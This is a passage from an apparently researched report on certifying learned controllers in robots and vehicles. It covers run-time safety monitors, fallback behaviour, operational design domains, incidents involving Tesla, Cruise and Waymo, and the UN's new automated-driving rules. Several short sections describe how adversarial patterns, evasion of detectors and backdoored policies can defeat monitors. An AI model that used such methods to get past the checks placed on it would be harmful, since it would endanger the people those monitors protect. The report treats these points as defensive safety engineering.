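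For many machines, a computer can solve this optimisation fast enough to run it at every step. The hard part is finding a valid h, as with any safe set. A predictive safety filter avoids some of that work by searching, at each step, for a sequence of commands that leads to a simple safe state, such as standing still. The search covers only a limited time ahead. In the same simulation it covered 1.5 seconds, so it could guarantee safety only up to 7.5 m/s, the highest speed from which the vehicle could stop in that time. For complicated machines, the certifier also needs evidence that the search always finishes before the next command is due.

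### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor that watches a single run of a program and can halt it can enforce only safety properties. The monitor rejects a run after finitely many steps, based only on those steps, so it would also reject every other run that begins with them. Every forbidden run therefore has a bad prefix, which is what defines a safety property.

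The robot's monitor can enforce "never faster than 2 m/s", but it can't enforce "eventually delivers every parcel", because halting the robot would prevent delivery. It also can't enforce a limit on a long-run rate, such as fewer than one collision per million hours. The monitor may well reduce collisions, but evidence for the resulting rate has to come from elsewhere.

A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties, because it has to be able to prevent the bad event. Schneider's monitor can stop a program between two instructions, but an 80 kg robot keeps moving after its software halts. To prevent contact with a rack, the monitor has to enforce the stricter rule that the robot can always stop in time. If somebody steps out from behind a rack half a metre ahead of a robot at full speed, no command will prevent contact. A truthful certificate would therefore guarantee that the robot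 never approaches a *detected* obstacle too fast to stop, provided the obstacle moves no faster than a stated speed.

### Why certifiers like monitors

A monitor of this kind provides the same guarantee whichever controller proposes the commands. Hobbs and colleagues point out that checking the monitor doesn't get harder as the controller grows more complex, and that the check doesn't have to be repeated when the controller changes. The guarantee covers even a policy with a backdoor, as long as the safe set excludes the harm in question.

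Safety standards can give credit for this division of labour. ISO 26262 permits ASIL decomposition, in which engineers split a demanding requirement between sufficiently independent components. They can split a requirement at ASIL D, the highest level, into two at level B, into one at C and one at A, or into one at D and one that needs only ordinary quality management. The last option suits a learned controller, because the monitor and the backup can take the whole of level D. But level D then applies to everything the monitor relies on, including whatever measures the distance to the obstacle, even if that is a neural network.

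The standards body ASTM has published F3269, a standard practice for safely bounding the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain "complex functions", such as learned controllers. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) describes the 2017 and 2021 editions as the first certification recommendations for run-time assurance, the aviation term for this architecture. Hobbs and Li consider run-time assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove more about neural networks.

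Still, the policy's quality matters, because monitors and brakes sometimes fail. Suppose they fail on one demand in 1,000. If the policy needs correcting once in 1,000 hours, a dangerous command will go uncorrected about once in a million hours. If a retrained version needs correcting once an hour, that rises to once in 1,000 hours, even though the monitor hasn't changed. Hobbs and colleagues therefore say that a monitor should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. Operators can easily log interventions, so a certificate could set a maximum rate and lapse if a new version of the policy exceeds it.

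### A monitor with a service record

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has worked on this principle in US Air Force F-16s since late 2014. It contains no machine learning, and the pilot takes the place of the unverified main controller. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at 5 g, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes within a margin of the ground, Auto GCAS flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

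In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

*Auto GCAS*, by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft, and Hobbs and Li gave the same figures in 2023. Between 1992 and 2004, the Air Force had 34 accidents in which F-16s flew into the ground, with 24 deaths, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*. Six earlier systems only warned the pilot, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they didn't change the accident rate. A warning doesn't help an unconscious pilot, and some warnings came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

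Twelve saves show that the system works, but they are too few to establish how often it fails. Even twelve successes in twelve emergencies would support only a claim of at least 78% reliability, at 95% confidence. The flight tests could support a stronger claim. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the test team carried out about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours. If all of them succeeded, the rule of three puts the failure rate in similar dives below about 1 in 500. Ordinary flying would take centuries to produce that many emergencies. A monitor is easier to test than a policy in this respect because testers can repeatedly create the situation it is designed to handle.

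The designers worried most about unnecessary interventions. They ranked the requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, prevent collisions. To decide what counted as interference, they had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They concluded that pilots wouldn't object to an automatic recovery that began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. This restraint limits how many accidents the system can prevent. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that it was meant to prevent up to 98% of the accidents in the historical record.

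Evidence on nuisance activations of Auto-GCAS in service comes from interviews. In research during its development, one pilot thought that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found in its first year that F-16 pilots generally trusted the system and that activations hadn't harmed their reputations. It also found that a display showing when the system is about to act could change how pilots fly. Lyons and colleagues had worried that pilots might use this display to take greater risks near the ground. Similarly, a learned policy that trains with a filter switched on may never learn to brake for itself, and the filter would then intervene more often.

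The record is good evidence for the architecture, but Auto GCAS has an easier job than the robot's monitor because mountains don't move and are already mapped. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* notes that the system relies on GPS and a digital terrain database. A warehouse has no comparable database of where people are about to step. The two systems should also respond differently to faults. Auto GCAS doesn't activate if a supporting subsystem has failed, which is sensible because an alert pilot is usually flying the aircraft. The robot has no pilot, so it should stop if its monitor has a fault.

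### Learned policies and learned monitors

There is much less experience with monitors around learned controllers. The 2025 satellite study by Henzinger and colleagues is encouraging because its monitor needs only observations of the satellite's state, not access to the controller. To warn in time, the monitor has to look ahead by the time the backup needs plus two observation periods, and it has to finish each check before the next observation. The warehouse robot takes one second to brake from full speed and its monitor checks every 0.05 seconds, so the monitor has to look at least 1.1 seconds ahead.

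In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer with a verified backup for robots run by large general-purpose models. Their paper is a research agenda, and certification over a product's lifetime is among the challenges it sets. They acknowledge that sensor noise and perception errors carry over into the scene description that the monitor would use. They want perception software to report "unknown" when its confidence is low, so that the monitor doesn't treat a guess as fact.

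Another kind of monitor checks whether the robot's inputs look unfamiliar. A typical detector scores how much each camera image differs from the training images and raises an alarm above some threshold. A safety filter intervenes when a command would lead out of the safe set, whatever the cause, but it can't detect that the warehouse has changed and no longer matches the policy's training. An unfamiliarity detector might pick up new lighting or packaging before the policy makes a serious mistake.

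These detectors usually have to learn from data which images are familiar, because nobody can write down the full set. This brings back the difficulty that the monitor was supposed to avoid. Unfamiliar images also aren't necessarily dangerous. A new poster may raise the alarm, while a visitor in a dark coat, who occupies a small part of an otherwise ordinary picture, may not. If a robot processes twenty images a second, or 72,000 an hour, a false alarm rate of 1% would produce 720 false alarms an hour. Limiting these to one in an eight-hour shift would require a rate of at most 1 in 576,000, and the threshold that achieves it will also miss more of the images that should raise the alarm.

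Detectors do even worse when the attacker adapts to them. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten published detectors of adversarial images and found ways past all of them. Similarly, the detector that caught 61% of the original attacks on drones caught only 3% of the redesigned ones. An unfamiliarity detector is useful as an early warning for the operator, but a certificate could state only its measured detection rate on a named set of images. By contrast, a filter with a proved safe set and reliable measurements can support a statement about every command the policy might issue.

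### When both channels share a sensor

In the SOTIF formula, a safety filter reduces the probability that nobody can control a critical event. Hess and colleagues show that an ideal filter would reduce that probability to zero, but only if the engineers know every relevant limit and disturbance and the assumption of perfect measurement holds.

Suppose the robot has two channels that can stop it for an obstacle: the learned policy and a monitor with emergency brakes. Each fails on one demand in 1,000, so if the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. Now suppose both channels use the same camera, and that one in ten of each channel's failures comes from the camera. The camera then fails once in 10,000 demands and takes both channels with it. The other failures remain independent, so the total is

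10⁻⁴ + (9 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴,

about once in 10,000 demands and a hundred times worse than the independent case. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the camera, so improving the monitor's software would barely help. To get down to two in a million, the engineers would have to show that only one failure in a thousand has a shared cause, which is very hard to establish from tests.

If an attacker controls the camera's view, the calculation no longer applies. A pattern that makes the rack look five metres farther away makes both the policy and the monitor fail on every pass.

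A shared sensor can also fail when the danger is greatest, without any fault or attack. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) describes the crash of an F-16 without Auto GCAS, which killed its pilot in Michigan one night in December 2020. The board blamed the pilot's failure to recover from spatial disorientation. The aircraft had two warnings based on height above the ground, which would have looked like useful redundancy on an ordinary test flight, but both relied on a single radar altimeter on its underside. The altimeter can't track the ground in extreme attitudes, and the board concluded that neither warning would have reached the pilot at any point in the final manoeuvres. A third warning used air pressure and didn't depend on the altimeter, but the investigators couldn't establish what height the pilot had set it for.

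False data can also make a backup dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues note that a navigation fault could lead Auto GCAS to roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers added hardware and software checks to prevent this. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX lacked such checks, and it contributed to two fatal crashes after acting on data from a single faulty sensor.

### What independence costs

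The monitor could have its own sensor, preferably of a different kind. The warehouse robot might use cameras for the policy and a laser scanner for the monitor. A printed pattern won't change the distances the scanner measures, and a mirror that causes errors in the scanner may not affect the cameras. But the benefit depends on the rule that combines the two sensors' outputs. The table assumes that each sensor independently misses one obstacle in 1,000.

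| Rule for stopping | Obstacles missed | Sensors an attacker must fool to hide an obstacle | Sensors an attacker must fool to force a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Two sensors, either can stop the robot | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 1 in 500 | 1 | 2 |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 3 in 1,000,000 | 2 | 2 |

For the warehouse robot, letting either sensor trigger a stop is probably best, since unnecessary stops there are usually harmless, though there will be more of them. If each sensor reports a phantom obstacle once in ten hours, a robot with two sensors will stop unnecessarily about every five hours. On a motorway, where a sudden stop can kill, requiring two out of three sensors to agree is more attractive, but the manufacturer then has to pay for a third sensor and show that it doesn't share the weaknesses of the other two.

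Another reply is to build the measurement error into the filter, as a perception contract does. If the sensor may overstate a distance by up to 0.5 m, the filter must limit the robot to 1.4 m/s instead of 2 m/s when the reading is 1.0 m. The robot may also stop up to half a metre short of a pallet it is meant to pick up, unless it has a separate, slower docking mode. Robust barrier functions treat disturbances the same way, by requiring the inequality to hold for the worst one allowed. For example, a 5% downhill slope would reduce the robot's braking from 2 to about 1.5 m/s², which lengthens its stopping distance from 1.0 m to 1.3 m.

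Auto GCAS lets pilots choose how much safety margin the system keeps. The normal setting keeps enough for most flying. Another setting reduces the margin so that pilots can fly low without unwanted recoveries, but it gives them less protection. A robot operator under pressure to deliver more parcels would be tempted to use the smaller margin all day, so the certificate should specify who may change the setting.

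No margin of this kind stops an attacker who can produce a larger error than the designer allowed for. A bumper that cuts the power on contact is much harder to fool, because no picture or laser can keep it from detecting a leg pressed against it. But it gives no warning before contact, so the robot must be moving slowly enough to stop within the bumper's depth. At 0.3 m/s the robot needs just over 2 cm to brake, and a soft bumper 5 cm deep is enough even if the brakes take a twentieth of a second to respond. At 2 m/s the bumper would have to be more than a metre deep.

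## Does restricting the operating conditions make the system certifiable?

Restricting the operating conditions helps a certifier if somebody can tell whether the conditions hold and if the machine can do something safe when they don't. A warehouse can often meet both requirements. Records on cars from Tesla, Cruise and Waymo show how either requirement can go unmet on public roads.

### How to write the conditions down

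An operational design domain (ODD) is the part of a certificate that begins with "if". Let C(t) mean that every listed condition holds at time t, and P(t) that the robot is behaving as claimed. The certified claim is then

C(t) ⇒ P(t), for every time t.

A safety claim restricted to operating conditions C(t) does not cover times when C(t) is false, so a manufacturer can make almost any claim true by adding conditions. For example, "The robot never hits anyone while the building is empty" is true of every robot. The certifier therefore has to compare the conditions in the claim with those where the customer will use the machine.

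The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation. It means the operating conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function", including limits on weather, geography and time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. ISO 34503, a standard for writing ODDs, sorts these conditions into scenery, environment and dynamic elements such as other traffic.

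Each condition needs a unit and a limit. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, derive such conditions for a self-parking car. They start from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, work back to the conditions that could cause it, such as rain, fog, poor light or a low sun, and divide each condition into measurable bands. For example, heavy rain starts at 0.77 cm per hour, and the thickest fog band is visibility below 60 m.

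A short specification for the warehouse robot might look like this.

| Condition | Limit | How anyone would know |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Aisles 1 to 12 on the stored map | The robot estimates its position |
| Light | At least 150 lux | A light sensor on the robot |
| Load | At most 120 kg | A scale under the platform |
| Floor | Dry, with slopes up to 3% | Tilt sensor and wheel slip, plus staff reports of spills |
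| People | Trained staff only | A badge reader on the door |
| Objects | Only kinds that appeared in testing | No reliable method |
| Intentions | Nobody is trying to cause harm | No reliable method |

The robot can measure the light and the load directly. It cannot tell a trained worker from a visitor, but the building's access system can. The last two conditions are much harder to check, because unfamiliarity detectors are too unreliable to verify the first of these and a hostile person may look exactly like a helpful one.

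### Can a system tell that it sees badly?

Even weather and light are hard to monitor if the system uses the same cameras to judge the conditions and to drive. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers and brakes under a driver's supervision, relies only on cameras and includes software that should detect when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), examined nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it reviewed the system either failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have affected three of the nine.

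Nine crashes among an estimated 2.4 million vehicles show that a system can leave its intended conditions without detecting it. They don't give a failure rate, particularly since NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have hidden other crashes. NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026. In its follow-up letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it asks Tesla which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise, how long the system takes to recognise the others, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. A certifier should ask for the same information before approving a system.

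Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose replacing the yes-or-no question of whether the car is inside its ODD with a running estimate of confidence. Their method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of how some probabilities depend on others, to combine the conditions observed at that moment with the quality of the training data, the test results and the perception network's uncertainty. They measure that uncertainty by running the perception network repeatedly with some neurons randomly switched off and seeing how much its answers vary.

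A simplified version for the warehouse robot, with invented numbers, shows how this works. The aisle is too dim 5% of the time. The robot's light sensor wrongly reports "bright" in 10% of dim aisles and correctly reports it in 98% of bright ones. When it reports "bright", the probability that the aisle is really dim is

(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.98) ≈ 0.0053.

If the camera network misses 5% of people in dim light and 0.1% in bright light, its expected miss rate is

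0.0053 × 0.05 + 0.9947 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0013,

or about one person in 800. When the sensor reports "dim", the same calculation gives about one in 28, and the robot should stop or slow down.

This research has so far produced a working proof of concept, but the method still needs a lot of judgement. Experts supply the initial probabilities, which operating data can later refine. The researchers measure how well a dataset covers a scenario by the share of samples that contain it, so 2,000 rainy pictures count the same whether they come from one shower or fifty. They also used simulated drives to adjust the ODD's limits automatically. One pair of the resulting rules, for fast driving in heavy rain, puts fog values below about 2,600 inside the ODD and higher values outside it. If that value is visibility in metres, as in the paper's list of conditions, the rules permit driving in thicker fog and forbid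 it in clearer air. An engineer would have to catch such a rule before it was written into a certificate.

The method also can't account for a cause that nobody put in the diagram. If somebody puts up a pattern that hides people from the camera, the light sensor still reports "bright" and the estimated miss rate stays at one in 800, while the real rate may be close to 100%.

### Getting out of the domain

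When a system nears the edge of its ODD or leaves it, the automotive standards that Hess and colleagues survey call for a controlled fallback that ends in a minimal risk condition, usually a stop in place or at the side of the road. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term is misleading, because SAE J3016 requires only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, and that risk need not be the lowest available.

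The fallback takes place at least partly outside the conditions that the certificate covers. Suppose the warehouse robot drives onto a wet patch at 2 m/s, takes half a second to detect that its wheels are slipping, and can brake at only 1 m/s² instead of the usual 2. It travels

2 × 0.5 + 2²/(2 × 1) = 3 m

before it stops, compared with 2 m on a dry floor. The certifier therefore needs braking tests on wet floors to support a certificate for dry ones. It helps if the robot can anticipate the change. If it slows to 1 m/s near the loading door whenever it rains, it needs only 1 m to stop on a wet patch.

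### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. Koopman reconstructs the next events from reports that Cruise commissioned. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her, and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Its software then detected abnormal wheel slip, caused by her trapped body, and stopped the taxi. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

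After a collision, Cruise's software could either keep the car still or pull it over out of traffic. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that when a car hit a pedestrian, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact and the car began to pull over. The choice depended on perception immediately after the crash, when the pedestrian was partly hidden from the lidar and the software had stopped tracking her. A remote assistance team could see what was happening, but it connected when the car was already moving.

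The technical investigation found no hardware or software fault, and Koopman classes the problem as a functional insufficiency, which SOTIF addresses. A certificate that guaranteed only a minimal risk condition after any collision would technically have been correct, because the taxi was at a stable stop 8.8 seconds after the impact, even though the pedestrian was still underneath it.

Cruise recalled the software on all 950 vehicles and reported that the corrected version would have kept the taxi still. Koopman argues that once the taxi lost track of a pedestrian it had probably hit, it should at least have needed the remote team's permission to move. The warehouse robot could follow a similar rule and stay still after any contact until a person releases it. This would prevent dragging, but it only works if somebody is available to respond.

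### When a whole fleet asks for help

Waymo's driverless taxis depended on remote staff in this way during a power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the reply. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that these requests began to far exceed their usual number at about 5 pm. Some cars waited at junctions for a reply, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Waymo had 829 cars operating in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which the car could not proceed without outside help.

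Waymo adds that more than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and that some had other causes, such as congestion. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. The city acknowledges that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, but the individual delays are well documented.

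Stopping and waiting may have been reasonable for each car alone. The problem was that the cars depended on remote staff answering quickly, an operating condition that is easy to leave out of an ODD. If each of 800 cars needed a minute of help once an hour, about 13 people would be kept busy. If a power cut made every car ask once every five minutes, it would take 160 people. Adding staff wouldn't help if the connection failed, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks.

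Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests and a way to mark a blackout area so that its cars ask for help less often. These are sensible fixes for another power cut, but an earthquake could cause different requests and also block the roads. After investigating several companies, US Senator Markey (2026) described the industry as "deeply opaque about its reliance on human operators". A certificate for a system that needs remote help should state the longest acceptable wait, the number of simultaneous requests the staff can handle, and what the vehicle does if nobody answers.

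In July 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles entering emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. In the accompanying letter, NHTSA rejects the idea that such scenes are rare edge cases. A developer could exclude them from the ODD, but a city taxi could still come upon one, because no one can predict where the next fire will be when the taxi sets out.

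### Conditions that exist only in the manual

Tesla's Autopilot shows what happens when the conditions of use are mainly advice. It keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, while the driver is supposed to watch the road throughout. In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 and found 467 relevant to its investigation. In 145 of those 467, the car left the road in slippery conditions, and NHTSA noted that using Autopilot in such conditions went against Tesla's recommendations. In another 211, the car hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard.

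The condition that the driver was paying attention failed particularly often. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the crash in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes for which investigators could work out the time. The drivers had still satisfied Autopilot's attention checks. NHTSA linked foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes and concluded that Tesla had combined weak controls on use with a system that invited too much confidence. These figures don't show whether Autopilot crashes more often than human drivers, because Tesla's data on crashes and use were incomplete.

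Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings and controls. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, citing 20 crashes in repaired cars. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) notes that part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and that drivers could easily reverse it.

An ODD can therefore support a safety claim only if something enforces it. The warehouse robot's manual might prohibit loads above 120 kg, but a supervisor with a late delivery may ignore it. A scale that prevents the robot from starting when the load is too heavy is much better evidence that the condition will hold.

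### Two ways to exploit the boundary

An attacker can cause harm while the robot stays within its ODD. The pattern that makes a blind corner look like open aisle works in a mapped aisle with a dry floor and good light. Every condition the robot can measure is satisfied, so nothing triggers a stop. Narrowing the measured conditions further doesn't help much and may help the attacker, because steady lighting and fixed routes make it easier to design a pattern that works on every pass.

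An attacker can also force the robot out of its ODD just by covering a lamp or pouring water on the floor. Laser interference has already kept a research vehicle stopped for a wall that wasn't there. If a supervisor needs ten minutes to release each stopped robot, an attacker who forces a stop every two minutes can keep five robots out of action indefinitely. Switching off the lights can stop the whole fleet at once, and the San Francisco power cut showed how one shared cause can overwhelm the people who are supposed to help.

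The danger of a forced stop depends on where and when it happens. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low. But Cruise acknowledges in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* that unexpected braking can increase the risk of a collision from behind. The Tesla result is weak evidence about attacks, because an attacker can wait to trigger the braking until a lorry is following closely.

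Relaxing the limits makes stops harder to force but lets the robot operate in conditions where its cameras work less well. A better solution for the warehouse is a fallback that doesn't need the cameras. If the robot stops in front of a fire exit and has not touched anyone, it could creep clear at 0.3 m/s, relying on a soft bumper that cuts the power on contact. If it has touched someone, it should stay where it is, because moving could drag the person, as happened in the Cruise crash.

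### Is "no attacker present" an honest condition?

A manufacturer could add "nobody is trying to cause harm" to the ODD. Any successful attack would then fall outside the certificate, and the certified claim would remain true. But the robot can't detect when this condition fails, so it would never start its fallback, and a customer who read only the claim would think it covered more than it does. The statement is accurate as a disclosure that nobody tested the robot against attack, but it is misleading as an operating condition unless somebody is responsible for making it true.

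Fences and access control can turn part of it into a condition that people can check. Hess and colleagues distinguish open environments from closed ones, in which engineers can specify every possible scenario in advance. No working warehouse is completely closed, but a locked door moves it in that direction. The site could replace "no attacker present" with conditions such as these:

- Only people with a valid badge can enter the aisles, and staff escort all visitors.
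- Staff inspect the walls and racks along the robot's routes every four hours.
- The robot accepts software updates only from a computer in a locked room.

An auditor can test the door, read the inspection log and try to install an unauthorised update. These measures reduce the set of people who can attack and the time an attack can last, but they don't eliminate the risk. The temporary worker who can tape a picture to a rack has a badge. In the earlier blind-corner example, the pattern caused one serious injury every twenty hours on average. If somebody puts it up just after an inspection, the expected number of injuries before the next one is

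0.05 × 4 = 0.2,

which is far too many for inspections to be the only protection.

The strongest restriction keeps people and moving robots apart. If opening any gate cuts the power to every robot inside, and the gates can't close until everybody has left, a pattern on the wall can make a robot hit a rack but not a person. The certifier can then rely on locks and switches, which existing standards cover, and an attacker has to defeat those before a robot can hurt anyone. However, the robots can no longer work among people, which may be why the warehouse bought them.

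A robotaxi operator can lock its depots and protect its software, but it can't control who stands at a junction or tapes something to a road sign. Nobody can enforce an operating condition that excludes attackers from a public road, so the certificate should state which attacks the evaluators tried and which they did not.

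## What have regulators approved so far?

Regulators have approved learned driving systems mostly because they accepted the manufacturer's safety procedures or because a human driver supervises the system. Few approvals contain a limit or a failure rate that an outsider could check. The new United Nations rules for driverless vehicles follow the same pattern, and the version that leads to certificates is not yet in force.

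### Two UN instruments with the same demands

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted rules for automated driving systems. The rules cover systems that do all the driving, so they exclude driver assistance.

WP.29 voted twice because its members belong to two overlapping treaties. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part in one vote, which was unanimous. That agreement provides for mutual recognition, so manufacturers can sell a vehicle from one member country in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China don't belong to it. They were among 13 countries that voted to add the same rules to a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

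The 1958 version is UN Regulation No. 185. It is still a draft in treaty law, although many reports described it as adopted in June. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months. Thirteen of the 62 parties would have to object to block it, which seems unlikely after a unanimous vote. The regulation should therefore enter into force at the end of January 2027, and no authority can issue an approval under it before then.

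The version under the 1998 Agreement, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, binds a country only once that country writes it into national law. The United States probably won't do so. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which by law must be specific and objective. There is no federal standard for automated driving, so a driverless taxi can operate in the United States without a federal certificate about how it drives. The law firm Sidley Austin expects the UN text to influence American regulators without becoming American law (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

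### What the manufacturer has to show

Both instruments require a safety management system, the manufacturer's organisation for finding and dealing with hazards throughout the vehicle's life. Independent auditors inspect it periodically. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The authority checks whether the simulator is credible and may run its own tests. Once the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must monitor them and investigate and report safety-relevant events. Each vehicle also carries a data recorder.

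The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. An approval will therefore mainly show that an authority examined the manufacturer's argument and found it convincing. The session report appears in *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

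This approach is reasonable because no fixed list of tests could cover an open road, and a manufacturer could train its system to pass a published list, as with refusal benchmarks. But two authorities may reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Under the 1958 agreement, manufacturers can choose where to apply, and the other countries must accept the more lenient authority's decision. In November 2026, WP.29's experts submitted a guidance document meant to make authorities' decisions more consistent.

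The required level of safety is at least that of a "competent and careful human driver". *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a UK Department for Transport consultation on British safety principles, proposes the same standard. The department explains that this is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. But members of the public at workshops held for the department often found the phrase ambiguous, and they described such a driver by behaviour, not by crash statistics. The department cites research by Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. This is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver, but it does not show how they compare with a competent and careful one.

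The requirements on behaviour have a similar problem. The January draft that Sidley quotes requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". This looks like a safety property, since no later good driving can undo a collision, but two engineers with a complete log could still disagree about what caused the crash. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety tried to settle such disagreements with formulas, but the UN rules set no quantitative performance requirements. When a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity", and it is hard to show from a log of the crash that the system did not aim to do so.

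### Operating conditions under the UN rules

Under UNECE Regulation 185, the manufacturer describes its own operational design domain (ODD) and has to show that its tests cover that domain. The safety case must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". Foretellix, which sells testing software, quotes the relevant paragraphs in its blog post *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*.

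The manufacturer therefore proposes both the target and the evidence that it was met. Suppose it divides its domain into 1,200 combinations of five kinds of weather, four levels of light, six road types and ten manoeuvres, and aims to test 95% of them. The 60 untested combinations could include every left turn on snow at night. An authority that looks only at the percentage would miss this, so it needs to see which combinations are untested and how often the vehicle will encounter them.

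Foretellix concludes that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation. The paragraphs it quotes don't fully support this, because they count real-world testing as one of three sources of evidence, but they do make it hard to rely on mileage alone. They also require tests at and beyond the edge of the domain, where the fallback has to work.

The rules call the end state of a fallback a "mitigated risk condition" instead of a "minimal risk condition". The new term doesn't specify what the vehicle should do after it stops, which mattered in the Cruise crash. According to summaries of working papers on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the UK listed this among the open questions in September. In October it suggested considering new requirements for vehicles that expect remote help and don't get it, as happened to Waymo's taxis in the San Francisco power cut. Another British paper identifies requirements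 in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision, so an authority could approve a vehicle without a prescribed way to check that it meets them.

### What the UN rules say about attackers and AI

The new rules largely rely on older ones to address deliberate attacks. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company Autocrypt, describes cybersecurity as a duty over the vehicle's whole life, consistent with UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity and UN Regulation 156 on software updates. The altered road sign therefore falls into the same gap between safety and security as it does under the voluntary standards.

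An authority could close some of this gap through the safety case. Vandalised signs are foreseeable, so the authority could reasonably ask for tests with patterns optimised against the manufacturer's own network. The approval would then at least record which attacks the tests covered.

The rules do not prescribe any technology, so a manufacturer may use a single neural network for the whole driving task, from camera images to commands. In October 2026 Japan asked the drafting group to examine such end-to-end systems, because engineers can't easily see why the network made a decision, reproduce that decision or find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposed identifying the problems first and then discussing whether these systems need separate requirements. WP.29 has planned at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to a mandate on GlobalAutoRegs.

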